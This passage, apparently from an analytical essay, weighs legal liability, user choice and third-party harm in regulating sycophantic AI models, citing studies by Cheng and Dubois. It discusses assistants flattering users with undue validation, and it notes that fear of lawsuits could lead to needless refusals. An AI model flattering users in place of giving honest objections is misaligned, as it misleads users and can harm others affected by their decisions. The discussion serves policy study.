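Liability for bad advice would give companies a financial reason to be careful, but it would be very hard to prove in court that mild validation caused a loss. A claimant usually has to show that the defendant's fault was more likely than not the cause. In the earlier example, agreeableness raised the share of decisions that turned out badly from 10.0% to 10.2%, so it would have caused only about 2% of the bad decisions. Fear of lawsuits could also make companies add disclaimers or refuse to give advice, which would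 hurt people who have nobody else to ask.

### Should adults be free to choose agreement?

Stopping adults from choosing a supportive assistant may seem paternalistic, since they already choose sympathetic friends and encouraging coaches. This objection is strongest when the decision affects only the user and she knows what she is choosing. Many users can't tell validation from an objective opinion, so they don't know what they are choosing. A clearly labelled setting would partly solve this.

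Letting users choose their assistant wouldn't protect other people. Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to repair a relationship after endorsing replies than after disapproving ones, and the other person in the quarrel had no say in which assistant was used. This is a reason to limit users' choice, but not a strong one, because nobody measured what happened to the other person.

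Companies could let users choose the assistant's tone while making sure it still raises important objections. A warm tone did not make endorsement more persuasive in those experiments, so the choice of tone alone may do little harm. Dubois and colleagues suggest exceptions for when people explicitly want reassurance. If a woman who has just left her husband asks for an evening of comfort, the assistant could comfort her without agreeing that her husband should never see the children.
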